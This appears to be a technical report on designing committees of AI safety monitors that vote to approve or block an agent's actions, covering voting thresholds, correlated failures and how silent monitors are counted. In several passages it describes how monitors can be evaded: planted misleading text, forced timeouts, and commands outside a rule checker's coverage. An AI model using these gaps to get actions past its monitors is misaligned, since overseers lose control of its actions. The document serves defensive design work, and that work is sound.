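Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied how best to combine the votes of members who share a goal but differ in ability. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, state the classic result for the special case in which each member's accuracy pᵢ is the same whichever alternative is correct and both alternatives are equally likely. Each vote should have a weight proportional to ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)), the log of the odds that the member is right. If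 one alternative is more likely or preferable from the start, the majority needed changes but the weights do not. A member's weight also does not depend on who else is in the group, so a designer can add a monitor without recalculating the other weights.

Shapley and Grofman's example has five members who are right 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% and 60% of the time. Following one of the two best members gives the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 87.7% for a simple majority. Voting with the optimal weights, about 2.20 for each strong member and 0.41 for each weak one, is right 92.7% of the time. The two strong members then decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't. Weights in the ratio 3 to 1 would produce the same decisions, so the exact values often don't matter.

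Under the general formulas, a monitor's flag and its approval can also have different weights. Suppose the rule-based checker flags 60% of harmful actions and 0.1% of harmless ones, while the other six monitors still flag 80% and 5%.

| Monitor | Weight of a flag | Weight of an approval |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | +6.40 | −0.92 |
| Each of the other six | +2.77 | −1.56 |

The checker seldom flags an action by mistake but misses many harmful ones, so its flag is strong evidence and its approval is weak evidence. If one action in a thousand is harmful and L/D is 100,000, the optimal rule blocks an action when the checker or at least two other monitors flag it.

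The weighted rule improves little on the simple two-flag rule. Unsafe approvals fall from 0.068% to 0.064%, false blocks rise from 3.30% to 3.37%, and the expected cost drops by about 3%. The weights also have to be estimated from test data. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) points out that when accuracies are unknown, no single rule is best for every set of true accuracies. Using the observed accuracies directly can give infinite weight to a monitor that made no mistakes in testing. The paper's bound implies that seven monitors with 90% accuracy would each need about 5,700 labelled cases to guarantee, with 95% probability, that every weight is within 0.5 of its true value. The bound is conservative, but a few dozen test cases are clearly too few.

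Grofman and colleagues describe a way to estimate each member's accuracy when the correct answers are unknown, using how often the member agrees with the majority. The method assumes that the two alternatives are equally likely. When harm is rare, a monitor that approves everything agrees with the majority almost all the time, so the method would give it a high accuracy estimate even though it never detects harm.

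Weighting votes helps more when monitors have very different weaknesses. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) tested twelve small language-model monitors on payment approvals while attackers planted misleading text. On new attacks, simple majority blocked 57.1% of correct payments and the best unweighted threshold blocked 33.2%. A vote with log-odds weights blocked 7.4% while approving 0.1% of fraudulent payments. This did not test the theorem, which assumes independence, because the attacks fooled several monitors at once. But it suggests that a designer should check whether some monitors are much easier to fool before giving them all equal votes.

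### When the most restrictive verdict wins

Many guardrail systems apply the strictest verdict that any check returns instead of counting votes. When the only verdicts are approve and block, this is the one-flag rule.

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail system from Oracle for applications built from one or more agents. Some of its checks run inside an agent and look for problems such as malicious instructions hidden in tool results. Others check messages between agents against rules written by the application's developer. Each violation maps to one of three interventions. "Reflection" gives the agent feedback without stopping it, "confirmation" pauses for the user's approval, and "block" stops the event. If checks disagree, block takes priority over confirmation, confirmation over reflection, and reflection over allowing the event. The system uses this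 rule because it is deterministic and doesn't require another model to settle disagreements.

With three models as the agent, attacks succeeded 27.1% to 30.9% of the time without a guardrail and 4.2% to 8.8% with MAS-Guard. The success rate on harmless tasks stayed above the lower end of the confidence interval for unguarded agents. The ablation experiments switched groups of checks on and off but did not vary the rule for combining verdicts. The results therefore support the system as a whole but do not show how a two-flag rule would have performed.

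There is good reason to expect that requiring a second flag would have done worse. In one test, a request about a quiz for a single student expanded into access to every student's records. The checks inside the agent and the structural checks on routes and formats let it through, and only the check on message content blocked it. When each check covers a different kind of violation, the others can't be expected to flag the same action, so requiring a second flag would let through violations that one check had caught.

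*One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) distinguishes hard constraints from preferences. An action must be permitted, within budget and based on valid evidence, and doing well on one condition cannot make up for failing another. The seven-monitor committee is different because all its members answer the same question, whether the action is harmful. A single flag is therefore noisy evidence of harm, and the formulas above apply. A committee can also combine the two approaches by letting the checker veto explicitly prohibited actions and counting the other monitors' votes.

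The one-flag rule requires each monitor to have a very low false-flag rate. With seven independent monitors, each can flag only about 0.14% of harmless actions if false blocks are to stay at 1%. An attacker can also block a legitimate action by getting one monitor to object. In Zanolini's first experiment, attackers often tried to stop legitimate payments, and requiring approval from every monitor blocked 98.5% of correct payments.

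### What averaging suspicion scores hides

Each monitor can return a suspicion score instead of a vote, and the gateway can block the action if the average score is above a cut-off. If every score is either 0 or 100, the cut-off is another way to set k. With seven monitors, a cut-off of 20 requires two flags, and a cut-off of 50 requires four.

Averaging graded scores reduces the effect of small random errors, but it can also hide a strong warning. *Back to Basics* (2026) includes a monitor prompt with a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 100 means the monitor is certain the agent did something unacceptable, 50 means it has no idea, and 0 means it is certain nothing is suspicious. Suppose one monitor has found proof that the database is live and returns 99, while the other six cannot tell and return 50. The average is 57, the same as if all seven monitors had been mildly suspicious and returned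 57.

The evidence in these two cases is different. Suppose each score is the probability of harm the monitor would give if harmful and harmless actions were equally common, and that the monitors have independent evidence. A score of 50 then adds nothing, so the first case gives odds of 99 to 1 that the action is harmful. In the second case, seven weak signals multiply to odds of about 7 to 1. If in fact only one action in a thousand is harmful, and an unsafe approval is a hundred times as bad as a false block, the gateway should block the action in the first case and run it in the second. No cut-off on the average score can produce both decisions, and a two-flag vote would also miss the first case because only one monitor has a reason to flag.

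Besanson gives the exact condition under which a weighted sum preserves a veto. With seven equal weights, a score of 100 from one monitor guarantees an average of only 14.3, because the other six may return 0. The cut-off must therefore be below 14.3 for one monitor's score of 100 always to stop the action. But a cut-off that low would also block every action on which all seven monitors have no idea. Besanson checked 264 combinations of weights and cut-offs for three gates. In 98 sets of responses, at least one gate had held the action, and the worst combination let the action through in 48 of them.

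A gateway can add the log-odds of the scores instead of averaging them, with a cap so that a score of 0 or 100 does not produce an infinite value. This works only if a score of 99 is nearly always right, which the designer has to check for each monitor. A simpler option is to keep the average but pause the action for review if any one monitor's score is above, say, 95.

The designer must also check what the score measures. The prompt in *Back to Basics* is meant to detect malicious agents, and it tells monitors to score plausible overreach below 75, even if it is materially harmful, unless there is some sign of bad intent. The agent in the database case made an honest mistake, so every monitor could score it below 75, even one that is certain the data will be lost.

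## Allowing for monitors that fail together

The error rates in the last section hold only if the monitors err independently. A modest departure from independence can undo most of the benefit of a committee. Suppose each of the seven monitors still flags 80% of harmful actions, but 5% of harmful actions have a flaw that none of the monitors can recognise. On the other 95%, each monitor flags about 84% and errs independently. With a threshold of two flags, 5.0% of harmful actions now run, compared with 0.037% under full independence. Neither lowering the threshold to one flag nor adding more monitors with the same blind spot would catch the 5% that every monitor misses.

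A tester can find the problem only by giving all seven monitors the same actions and comparing which actions each one missed. Testing the monitors one at a time would not reveal it, because each has the same 80% detection rate in both cases.

### How many independent votes a panel is worth

A standard way to measure the loss is the effective number of votes, a formula from survey statistics. For n monitors it is

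n / (1 + (n − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two monitors' errors. It is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if the monitors always err on the same cases. The result is the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of the n correlated ones. Seven monitors are worth seven votes if φ is 0, about 3.2 if φ is 0.2 and about 2.1 if φ is 0.4. As n grows, the number approaches 1/φ, so with a correlation of 0.4 no committee of any size is worth more than 2.5 votes.

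Measured correlations for language models are in this range. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven model families questions about how one sentence relates to another. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. On 1,000 questions with three possible answers, the average error correlation was 0.39, and the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. All nine gave the same answer on 319 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong.

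The majority was right 72.0% of the time, 22 percentage points below what independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have achieved. On two other sets of questions the shortfall was 14.0 and 7.6 points. The 7.6-point shortfall was on the set with only two possible answers, which is the closest to an approve-or-block vote. Even there, the nine judges were worth only 2.48 independent votes, and the best single judge beat the majority, 91.2% to 88.7%.

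Adding more judges barely helped. On the main set, five judges were worth 1.96 votes on average, and the next four added 0.22. Established methods of combining the votes, including weighting by accuracy, didn't help much either. They closed at most 11% of the gap, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers.

Some of the shortfall may arise because some questions are hard for everyone. Kohli allowed for this by grouping the questions by how much the human annotators disagreed. With ten groups, between 66% and 87% of the shortfall remained. This does not fully rule out shared difficulty, because a question can be easy for people and hard for every model, but either cause has the same consequence for a committee of models. Kohli also cites a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues (2025), in which models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

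These figures come from language questions, many chosen because people disagree about them, and from models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since surpassed. A designer should measure the correlation for the actual committee instead of copying 0.39. Designers also should not use the effective number as the number of monitors in the last section's formulas. In the blind-spot example the correlation is 0.21, so the effective number for the seven monitors is 3.1 votes. Three independent monitors with a one-flag rule would let 0.8% of harmful actions run, but the seven correlated monitors let 5% run.

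### Close votes and lopsided votes

In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven models judge whether 3,241 candidate solutions to programming problems were correct, without running the code, and checked their answers against a full set of tests. The panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Its majority was right 82.4% of the time overall, but only 62.1% of the time on the 525 solutions that split the judges four to three.

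Sending only the close votes to a person would miss most of the panel's errors. Of the 569 errors, 199 were on four-to-three votes. The other 370 were on votes with wider margins, because far more votes were lopsided than close.

Close votes are a better sign of wrong rejections than of wrong acceptances. The panel rejected 33.7% of correct solutions on close votes and 7.5% on wider ones, while it accepted 53.6% of incorrect solutions on close votes and 39.1% on wider ones. These rates imply that about three-quarters of the wrong acceptances, which correspond to a monitor committee's unsafe approvals, came on votes of at least five to two. An extra review of close votes would therefore mostly recover harmless actions that the committee was about to block, and would miss most of the harmful ones it was about to run.

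Shu then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests. Replacing one vote out of seven can change a majority decision only if the vote was four to three. Replacing a randomly chosen judge therefore raised accuracy only on those votes, by 11.2 percentage points. Overall accuracy rose to 84.3%, but the effective number of votes fell from 2.61 to 2.57, a change that could be due to chance. A designer who judged the new check by that number alone would have rejected it, even though it improved accuracy.

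The experiment favoured the replacement because its tests were a subset of those that defined the right answer, so it could never reject a correct solution. The partial tests alone (87.6%) and the best single judge (87.2%) both did better than any version of the panel. The improvement is therefore a reason to add a different kind of check to a committee that must exist anyway, but it is weak support for having a panel of similar judges at all.

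By the same arithmetic, one timeout changes the decision under the sample rule only if the silent monitor would have approved and its vote would have brought the total to exactly four approvals. If hard cases cause both timeouts and split votes, votes will tend to be missing from the decisions where the committee is already least reliable.

### Two lists of monitors that may fail together

The average correlation between monitors' errors describes ordinary cases, but an attacker looks for unusual ones. Suppose two monitors each err on 5% of actions, independently, except that one action in 10,000 misleads both. The correlation between their errors is about 0.002, which looks like independence, but an attacker who finds such an action can submit it every time.

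Designers of fault-tolerant computer systems deal with this by listing which components may fail together, without assigning probabilities. Each entry is a fail-prone set, and the system has to work as long as the components that actually fail all belong to one entry. Zanolini applies the idea to AI monitors and keeps two lists, because a monitor can be wrong in two directions:

- The wrong-approval list contains sets of monitors that may all approve the same harmful action.
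- The lost-approval list contains sets of monitors that may all fail to approve the same harmless action, because they wrongly block it or stay silent.

If the gateway requires a fixed number of approvals, silent monitors belong only on the lost-approval list, because silence on a harmful action adds nothing towards that number. This does not hold under simple majority, as the database case showed, and the next section discusses how to count silence. A monitor that an attacker controls completely can do anything, so it belongs on both lists.

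Earlier work on fault tolerance mostly used a single list, since a faulty computer may both lie and withhold its vote. For monitors, this can be far too pessimistic. If a provider outage can silence five models, a single list implies that those five could also approve a harmful action together, which an outage cannot make them do.

### How many failures a threshold can tolerate

If the lists limit only how many monitors may fail, not which ones, we need only the largest number of failures of each kind. Let a be the most monitors that may wrongly approve the same harmful action, and b the most that may wrongly block or stay silent on the same harmless one. The gateway runs an action if at least t of the n monitors approve it.

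- A harmful action can get a approvals. The rule is safe only if t is at least a + 1.
- A harmless action may get only n − b approvals. The rule is live only if t is at most n − b.

A threshold that meets both conditions exists only if a + 1 ≤ n − b, or

n ≥ a + b + 1.

With seven monitors, a and b can therefore add up to at most six.

| Wrong approvals (a) | Wrong blocks or silences (b) | Approvals to require (t) |
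|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| 3 | 4 | no threshold works |

The sample rule, which requires four approvals, tolerates three wrong approvals and three lost approvals. Requiring six approvals, which is the two-flag rule from the last section, tolerates five wrong approvals but only one lost approval. Two timeouts make this rule block every harmless action, though it looked attractive when every monitor answered.

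When several thresholds work, the designer can choose to tolerate more wrong approvals or more lost ones. Suppose a is 1 and b is 3. If the rule requires two approvals, it is safe however many monitors fall silent, and it stays live with up to five lost approvals. If it requires four, it is live however many monitors can be wrong about harmful actions, and it stays safe with up to three wrong approvals. Zanolini recommends building the rule from whichever list the designer knows better.

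If a + b is seven or more, no voting rule can always decide correctly. Suppose three monitors may wrongly approve a harmful action and four may wrongly block a harmless one. The gateway receives approvals from monitors 1, 2 and 3 and blocks from the other four. The action could be harmful, with the three approvals wrong, or harmless, with the four blocks wrong. The votes are identical in both cases, so any rule must make the same decision in both and will be wrong in one.

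### When it matters which monitors fail

The counting condition assumes that any group of a given size can fail together. A designer usually knows more about which groups can. Suppose the seven monitors rely on different evidence about the database. Monitors 1, 2 and 6 check the company's inventory, which wrongly labels the database as an old copy. Monitors 3, 4 and 5 search the company's code for programs that use the database, and monitor 7, the human reviewer, looks at its live traffic. One provider runs all five language models.

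| Shared cause | Monitors affected | May wrongly approve together | May lose approvals together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory is wrong | 1, 2, 6 | yes | yes |
| Code search is misleading | 3, 4, 5 | yes | yes |
| Human is mistaken or away | 7 | yes, if mistaken | yes |
| Model provider goes down | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | no | yes |

The largest set that may wrongly approve has three monitors, and the largest that may lose approvals has five. The counting condition therefore requires at least 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 monitors, so with only seven, no threshold is both safe and live.

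A different rule does work. The gateway runs the action only if the monitors that approve it rely on at least two different sources. If the inventory is wrong, monitors 1, 2 and 6 may all approve the deletion, but the gateway blocks it because they share a source. If the provider goes down during a harmless action, the checker and the human can still approve it, since they rely on different sources. No minimum number of approvals would block the deletion with three approvals and allow the harmless action with two.

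The general condition, which Zanolini calls cross-cover, is that no set on the wrong-approval list, combined with any set on the lost-approval list, contains every monitor. If two such sets did contain every monitor, the gateway could again receive the same votes for a harmful action and a harmless one. When the condition holds, it always works to run the action unless all the monitors that approved it belong to a single set on the wrong-approval list. This rule is safe because a harmful action can get approvals only from within one such set. It is live because the approvals a harmless action keeps never all come from within one such set.

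The counting condition is a special case, because two sets of a and b monitors can together include all n monitors exactly when a + b is at least n.

The condition can fail because of silence alone. Suppose the provider may go down at night, when the human is asleep. The lost-approval list then includes monitors 1 to 5 and 7, which together with the three that rely on the inventory make up the whole committee. The gateway would receive a single approval, from the checker, both for a harmless action and for a harmful one that the inventory mislabels, so no rule could allow the first and block the second. The designer has to change the committee or accept that harmless actions will wait until morning. Moving monitor 5 alone to a second provider would be enough, because an outage at either provider would then leave monitors from two sources able to approve. Moving 3 and 4 along with it would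 not work, because an outage at the second provider would leave only the three monitors that rely on the inventory.

Giving monitors unequal weights can sometimes have the same effect as counting sources, and it could here. In other cases no weights work, as in a small example from Zanolini that can be read as a committee of four monitors. Monitors 1 and 2 share one source, and 3 and 4 share another. Monitors 1 and 3 share one provider, and 2 and 4 share another. A bad source can cause wrong approvals, and a provider outage can cause silence.

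Safety requires the weights of monitors 1 and 2 to total less than the threshold, and likewise those of 3 and 4, so all four weights total less than twice the threshold. Liveness requires the weights of 2 and 4 to reach the threshold, and likewise those of 1 and 3, so the same four weights total at least twice the threshold. No choice of weights and threshold can meet both requirements. Requiring an approval from each source works, because either outage leaves one monitor working on each source.

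### Counting sources in a payment test

Zanolini tested these ideas on the payment committee from the last section. Each of its twelve monitors was one of four small language models reading one of three sources: the invoice, the company's own record of the vendor, or the vendor's website. Zanolini deliberately misled some of the monitors, in some cases towards approving fraudulent payments and in others towards blocking correct ones.

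A first experiment put all the sets of monitors that were misled together on a single list, without separating those misled into approving fraud from those misled into blocking. Two sets on the list together covered the whole committee, which implied that no voting rule could be both safe and live. But both sets had been misled into blocking, so neither could cause an unsafe approval. The sets misled into approving fraud were exactly the three groups of four monitors that shared a source, while those misled into blocking had eight to ten members from different sources.

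Having formed this interpretation after seeing the data, Zanolini fixed new predictions in advance and tested them on new payments. Again, the monitors misled into approving a fraudulent payment shared a source, except on 0.1% of fraudulent payments. The design partly explains this pattern, since each monitor read only one source. But monitors with different sources could still have approved the same fraud, and they almost never did.

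In this second experiment, a rule requiring approvals from at least two sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best counting rule, the log-odds vote from the last section, blocked 7.4%. Both approved 0.1% of fraudulent payments. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in correct payments blocked was 3.3 to 9.8 percentage points. Zanolini chose the counting rules' settings using half of the attacks and compared all the rules on the other half.

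The difference was larger when each rule faced the attack that harmed it most. The two-source rule then blocked 10% of correct payments, the weighted vote blocked 60%, and simple majority blocked all of them.

The experiment also tested a stricter prediction, that cross-cover would hold for every measured attack, and this prediction failed. One attack misled ten of the twelve monitors into blocking correct payments at least half of the time, and the other two both read the invoice. When only those two approve, the payment may be correct, or the invoice may have misled them into approving a fraud. No rule for these twelve monitors can therefore be both safe and live against every attack in the test. Under the criteria fixed in advance, this made the study's main result negative. The two-source rule still had the lower error rate over the whole test, but it has no worst-case guarantee.

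Adding a rule-based checker as a thirteenth monitor fixed the problem for the attacks in the test. The checker compared the payment with the vendor record, so when the attack left two approvals from monitors reading the invoice, it supplied an approval from a second source. The two-source rule then blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best counting rule. In a plain count, a misled majority of the thirteen monitors could have outvoted the checker.

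A checker will still give the wrong answer if its record is wrong. If an attacker can corrupt one record and also mislead every language model on the same action, a single checker is not enough. Three checkers using three independent records would be enough, because two of them would still approve a correct payment. Records that copy from the same source count as one.

Counting sources helps a committee most when some of its monitors, but not all, can be misled into blocking. In a further test without advance predictions, Zanolini used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which were much harder to mislead. The two-source rule and several counting rules all made no errors on the test cases, so counting sources gave no added benefit. Requiring every monitor to approve still blocked 31% of correct payments. With three monitors that all ran DeepSeek-V3.2, no rule helped much, and the best one blocked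 34.5%.

The study covers one artificial task in which independent records can confirm every detail of a payment. A database deletion may be checkable in the same way if there is an inventory, a traffic log and a code search to consult. An action such as sending an apology to a customer may have no second source. The study also provides little evidence about non-response, because only 85 of about 112,000 verdicts were unusable. A designer has to work out which monitors may stop responding together by looking at which ones share providers, networks and credentials.

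### Diversity limits, weighted approvals and vetoes

He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, take a different approach for agents that manage cloud infrastructure. The gateway first scores how serious a proposed change could be, based on how much it affects, the privileges it needs, how hard it is to reverse, how sensitive the data are, and how much evidence is missing. In their tests, this score determined whether the committee had two, four or seven monitors. The decision then depends on three main conditions.

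- **Diversity.** No two monitors on the committee may have an error correlation above a set limit. Further limits require a mix of model families and of roles, such as security auditor or database administrator.
- **Weighted approval.** Each approval adds the monitor's weight multiplied by its confidence, which the gateway calibrates from past performance. The total must reach a threshold.
- **Vetoes.** The change fails if a monitor in a critical role rejects it with high enough confidence.

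For more serious changes, the correlation limit is lower and the approval threshold is higher. If the gateway cannot find a diverse enough committee, it rejects the change or refers it to someone else.

He and Yu used 500 synthetic scenarios to evaluate the system, involving server clusters, databases and access permissions. They used 100 to set the weights, confidence scores and correlation estimates, and the other 400 for testing. The results below cover the 250 safe and 120 unsafe test scenarios, each run five times, and leave out the 30 ambiguous ones.

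| Method | Unsafe approvals | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent reviews its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Committee using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full system | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Full system without diversity | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Full system without vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| Full system without confidence weighting | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| Full system with the same general role for every monitor | 14.8% | 15.1% |

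The committee that used one model was no better at stopping unsafe changes than an agent reviewing its own work. Giving every monitor the same general role also greatly increased both unsafe approvals and false blocks, so using different models was not enough by itself. In this test, removing the vetoes raised unsafe approvals from 0.3% to 3.7% and lowered false blocks only slightly.

The 0.3% figure is about two unsafe approvals in 600 trials. It comes from scenarios that He and Yu generated from templates and labelled themselves, and the 100 scenarios they used for calibration came from the same collection. A live system would have to calibrate on past changes, which may resemble new changes less closely than the calibration scenarios resembled the test scenarios. The median decision time ranged from 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on how serious the change was.

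They also simulated stronger correlation by resampling the monitors' recorded answers. Unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% with no correlation to 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5 and 8.4% at full correlation. The system seems to tolerate moderate correlation, but its error rate stays low only if the monitors don't all fail on the same cases.

This makes the correlation estimates important, and the payment study gives reason to doubt them when somebody is trying to mislead the monitors. Zanolini compared several ways of predicting which pairs of monitors would be misled together. Sharing a source predicted this well (rank correlation 0.70), but using the same model family did not (0.01), nor did making the same errors on ordinary payments (−0.11). The last figure rests on little data, because the monitors made few errors on ordinary payments. Still, a correlation limit based on ordinary cases could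 pass a committee whose members all depend on the same record.

In He and Yu's Semantic Quorum Assurance, every monitor receives the same record of what the agent saw and did, along with whatever system data its role allows it to read. The paper lists false evidence among the threats to the system, and a false entry in the shared record would reach the whole committee. A designer could keep the system's weights and vetoes and also require that the approvals rest on at least two independent sources.

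Monitors in this system cannot abstain, and a change can pass only if every monitor on the committee submits a valid signed vote. One monitor that never answers therefore stops the change, however the others voted. If a designer relaxed that requirement so that a slow monitor could not hold up the system, a timeout by a monitor with a veto would no longer stop the change, because the veto applies only if the monitor votes to reject.

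## Deciding what a missing answer counts as

In He and Yu's system, a monitor's silence stops the change, but in the database case silence allowed the deletion. A gateway can count a non-response as an approval, count it as a block, drop it from the count, or treat it as evidence about the action. Counting it as a block is fail-closed, and counting it as an approval is fail-open. Dropping it is also fail-open, because a dropped vote doesn't count against running the action, though designers may think of this option as neutral. Treating it as evidence can be fail-open or fail-closed, depending on when the monitor tends to fall silent.

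### Error rates when monitors fall silent

This hypothetical example uses the seven monitors from the threshold calculations, with four flags needed to block an action. When a monitor answers, it flags 80% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones. Each monitor is silent 10% of the time, independently of the action and of the other monitors. That rate is high, but Persona Guardrail's system missed its time target on up to 10% of calls.

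If silence counts as an approval, a monitor counts as flagging a harmful action with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If silence counts as a flag, the probability is 0.72 + 0.1 = 0.82. The error rates then follow from the same formulas as before. If the gateway ignores silent monitors, it blocks the action when flags outnumber approvals among the votes cast, and it needs a rule for ties.

| Treatment of a silent monitor | Unsafe approvals | False blocks |
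|---|---|---|
| (No monitor is ever silent) | 3.3% | 0.02% |
| Counts as an approval | 10.2% | 0.01% |
| Dropped, and a tie runs the action | 6.4% | 0.03% |
| Dropped, and a tie blocks the action | 3.0% | 0.14% |
| Counts as a block | 2.3% | 1.1% |

The tie rule matters because exactly six monitors answer in 37% of decisions, and six votes can split evenly. Letting ties block the action cuts unsafe approvals by more than half and makes false blocks nearly five times as common.

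Two of the treatments produce fewer unsafe approvals than a committee whose monitors always answer. Some of the monitors that didn't answer would have wrongly approved the harmful action, and counting them as blocks happens to prevent those mistakes.

If one action in a thousand is harmful, counting silence as a block has the lowest expected loss of these treatments when an unsafe approval is more than about 1,300 times as bad as a false block. When it is between 33 and 1,300 times as bad, leaving silent monitors out of the count and blocking the action on a tie has the lowest loss. Between 5 and 33 times, leaving them out and letting the action run on a tie does. Counting silence as an approval has the lowest loss only when an unsafe approval is less than 5 times as bad.

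A designer who wants more caution can also lower the threshold. If three flags are enough to block and silence counts as an approval, unsafe approvals are 2.1% and false blocks 0.28%. Both rates are lower than when four flags are needed and silence counts as a block. So when silence is random, counting it as a block is an inefficient way to make the committee stricter.

Its advantage appears when several monitors stop responding at the same time. Suppose the provider that runs all five language models goes down. If silence counts as an approval, only the checker and the human can flag an action, so neither the four-flag nor the three-flag rule can stop a harmful one. If silence counts as a block, the gateway has five blocks for every action and stops everything. If the gateway drops the silent monitors, the checker and the human decide alone.

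### Silence as evidence

A monitor may time out more often on harmful actions, for instance because they take longer to investigate. Suppose it times out on 15% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones, and is as accurate as before when it answers. It now has three possible outcomes, and the log-odds method from the section on thresholds gives each a weight:

- Flag: ln((0.85 × 0.80)/(0.95 × 0.05)) = +2.66
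- Approval: ln((0.85 × 0.20)/(0.95 × 0.95)) = −1.67
- Timeout: ln(0.15/0.05) = ln 3 = +1.10

A timeout therefore counts towards blocking, with about 40% of the weight of a flag. The weights of a flag and an approval are each 0.11 lower than they would be without timeouts, because answering on time is weak evidence that the action is harmless.

In the database case, the gateway received three approvals, two flags and two timeouts. With these rates, the five votes are 2.4 times as likely for a harmful action as for a harmless one. Including the two timeouts raises the ratio to 12.3. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a gateway that ignores the timeouts should block the deletion only if an unsafe approval is more than about 420 times as bad as a false block. For a gateway that uses the timeouts as evidence, the threshold is about 80 times.

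Dropping a silent monitor gives its silence a weight of zero. This is correct only if silence is equally common on harmful and harmless actions, because the ratio of the two rates is then 1 and ln 1 = 0. A designer who drops missing votes assumes this, even if no one has checked it.

Silence can also depend on how the monitor would have voted. Suppose each monitor is still silent on 10% of harmful actions, but only when it would have flagged them, as happened with monitors 4 and 5. Unsafe approvals then rise from 3.0% to 4.3% if the gateway drops silent monitors and blocks on ties, and from 10.2% to 12.6% if silence counts as an approval. If silence counts as a block, unsafe approvals are 3.3%, the same as with full turnout, because every silent monitor would have voted to block.

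To use silence as evidence, the designer needs data on when it occurs. The data must come from labelled test actions run with the same deadline and load as the live system, because a test that allows unlimited retries will record few timeouts. The test also needs many actions. If 100 harmful and 100 harmless actions give the rates above, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 1.1 to 7.9. With 1,000 of each, it runs from 2.2 to 4.1.

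Little data has been published on this. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested a single monitor that can return "allowed", "violation" or, when its record of earlier events is incomplete, "unknown". It returned "unknown" on 6 of 120 harmful test actions and 2 of 120 harmless ones. That is also a ratio of three, but with so few cases it could easily be chance.

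The designer should measure each cause of silence separately. Suppose outages silence the monitor on 4% of both harmful and harmless actions, and long investigations silence it on another 11% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. An outage then has a weight of zero, and a long investigation has a weight of ln 11 = 2.4, almost as much as a flag. Using the combined weight of 1.1 for both would give outages too much weight and long investigations too little.

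Adding the weights also assumes that non-responses are independent. If each timeout triples the odds of harm, five independent timeouts would multiply them by 3⁵ = 243. But if a single provider outage unrelated to the action caused all five, the odds should not change. An attacker can also make the estimates wrong, for example by hiding a harmful command in a file so long that monitors time out.

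### Errors and missing policies in XACML

Access-control software has long had to decide what to do when a check gives no answer. OASIS, a standards body, publishes XACML, a language for rules about who may access what. In XACML, a decision point evaluates the rules and an enforcement point grants or refuses access, as a gateway runs or blocks an action. The decision point returns one of four results:

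- Permit
- Deny
- Indeterminate, if it could not evaluate the request, for instance because of a network error or missing information
- NotApplicable, if it has no policy that covers the request

The standard describes three kinds of enforcement point. A deny-biased one refuses access unless the result is Permit, and a permit-biased one grants access unless the result is Deny. The standard doesn't define what the third, the base version, does when the result is Indeterminate or NotApplicable. A gateway whose specification covers only approve and block has the same gap.

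When several rules or policies apply, a combining algorithm merges their results. The table applies four of these algorithms to seven monitors, assuming that each monitor with an error could have returned either Permit or Deny.

| Results from the seven monitors | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | Deny-unless-permit | Permit-unless-deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Permit, 6 Deny | Deny | Permit | Permit | Deny |
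| 1 Permit, 6 errors | Indeterminate | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| 1 Deny, 6 errors | Deny | Indeterminate | Deny | Deny |
| 7 errors | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Deny | Permit |
| 7 NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | Deny | Permit |

The names can mislead a designer. "Deny-unless-permit" is less strict than it sounds, because a single approval overrides six votes to block, although it does block the action when all seven monitors fail. "Permit-unless-deny" lets any one monitor block an action, as in the one-flag rule, but allows every action when all seven fail. A designer who wants a one-flag rule that also fails closed on errors would combine deny-overrides with a deny-biased enforcement point.

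Under deny-overrides, the result also depends on what a failed check could have returned. XACML labels each error by whether the check could have returned a Permit, a Deny, or either. If it could not have returned a Deny, a Permit from another rule stands, because the missing answer could not have changed the result.

A gateway can do something similar by counting the silent monitors first as approvals and then as blocks. If the decision is the same both times, the missing votes are not pivotal and no default is needed. In the example with 10% silence, at least one vote is missing in 52% of decisions, but the missing votes are pivotal for only 7.8% of harmful actions and 1.1% of harmless ones. In the database case, the missing votes were pivotal because the two silent monitors could have raised the number of blocks from two to four.

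OASIS recommends writing policies so that the result is Deny when no policy covers a request. It gives the example of web addresses, which a user can write in several equivalent forms. If a rule recognises only one form, the others match no policy, and a server that treats NotApplicable as Permit will let them through. A rule-based monitor has the same weakness if it returns "approve" whenever none of its rules match. An agent could then get a deletion past it by using a command that its rules don't cover.

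The standard also warns about rules that grant access unless some bad fact is known, such as that the applicant is a credit risk. Such a rule may grant access because the fact is unavailable, and the applicant may be able to suppress it. "Run the action unless enough monitors object" has this form, so anyone who can silence the monitors can get actions approved. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor to XACML, keeps the four results and these combining algorithms.

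### Kubernetes and the cost of a closed default

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, is more like a gateway. Before creating or changing something, its central server can send the request to outside services called admission webhooks. A validating webhook can reject the request, and a mutating webhook can also modify it.

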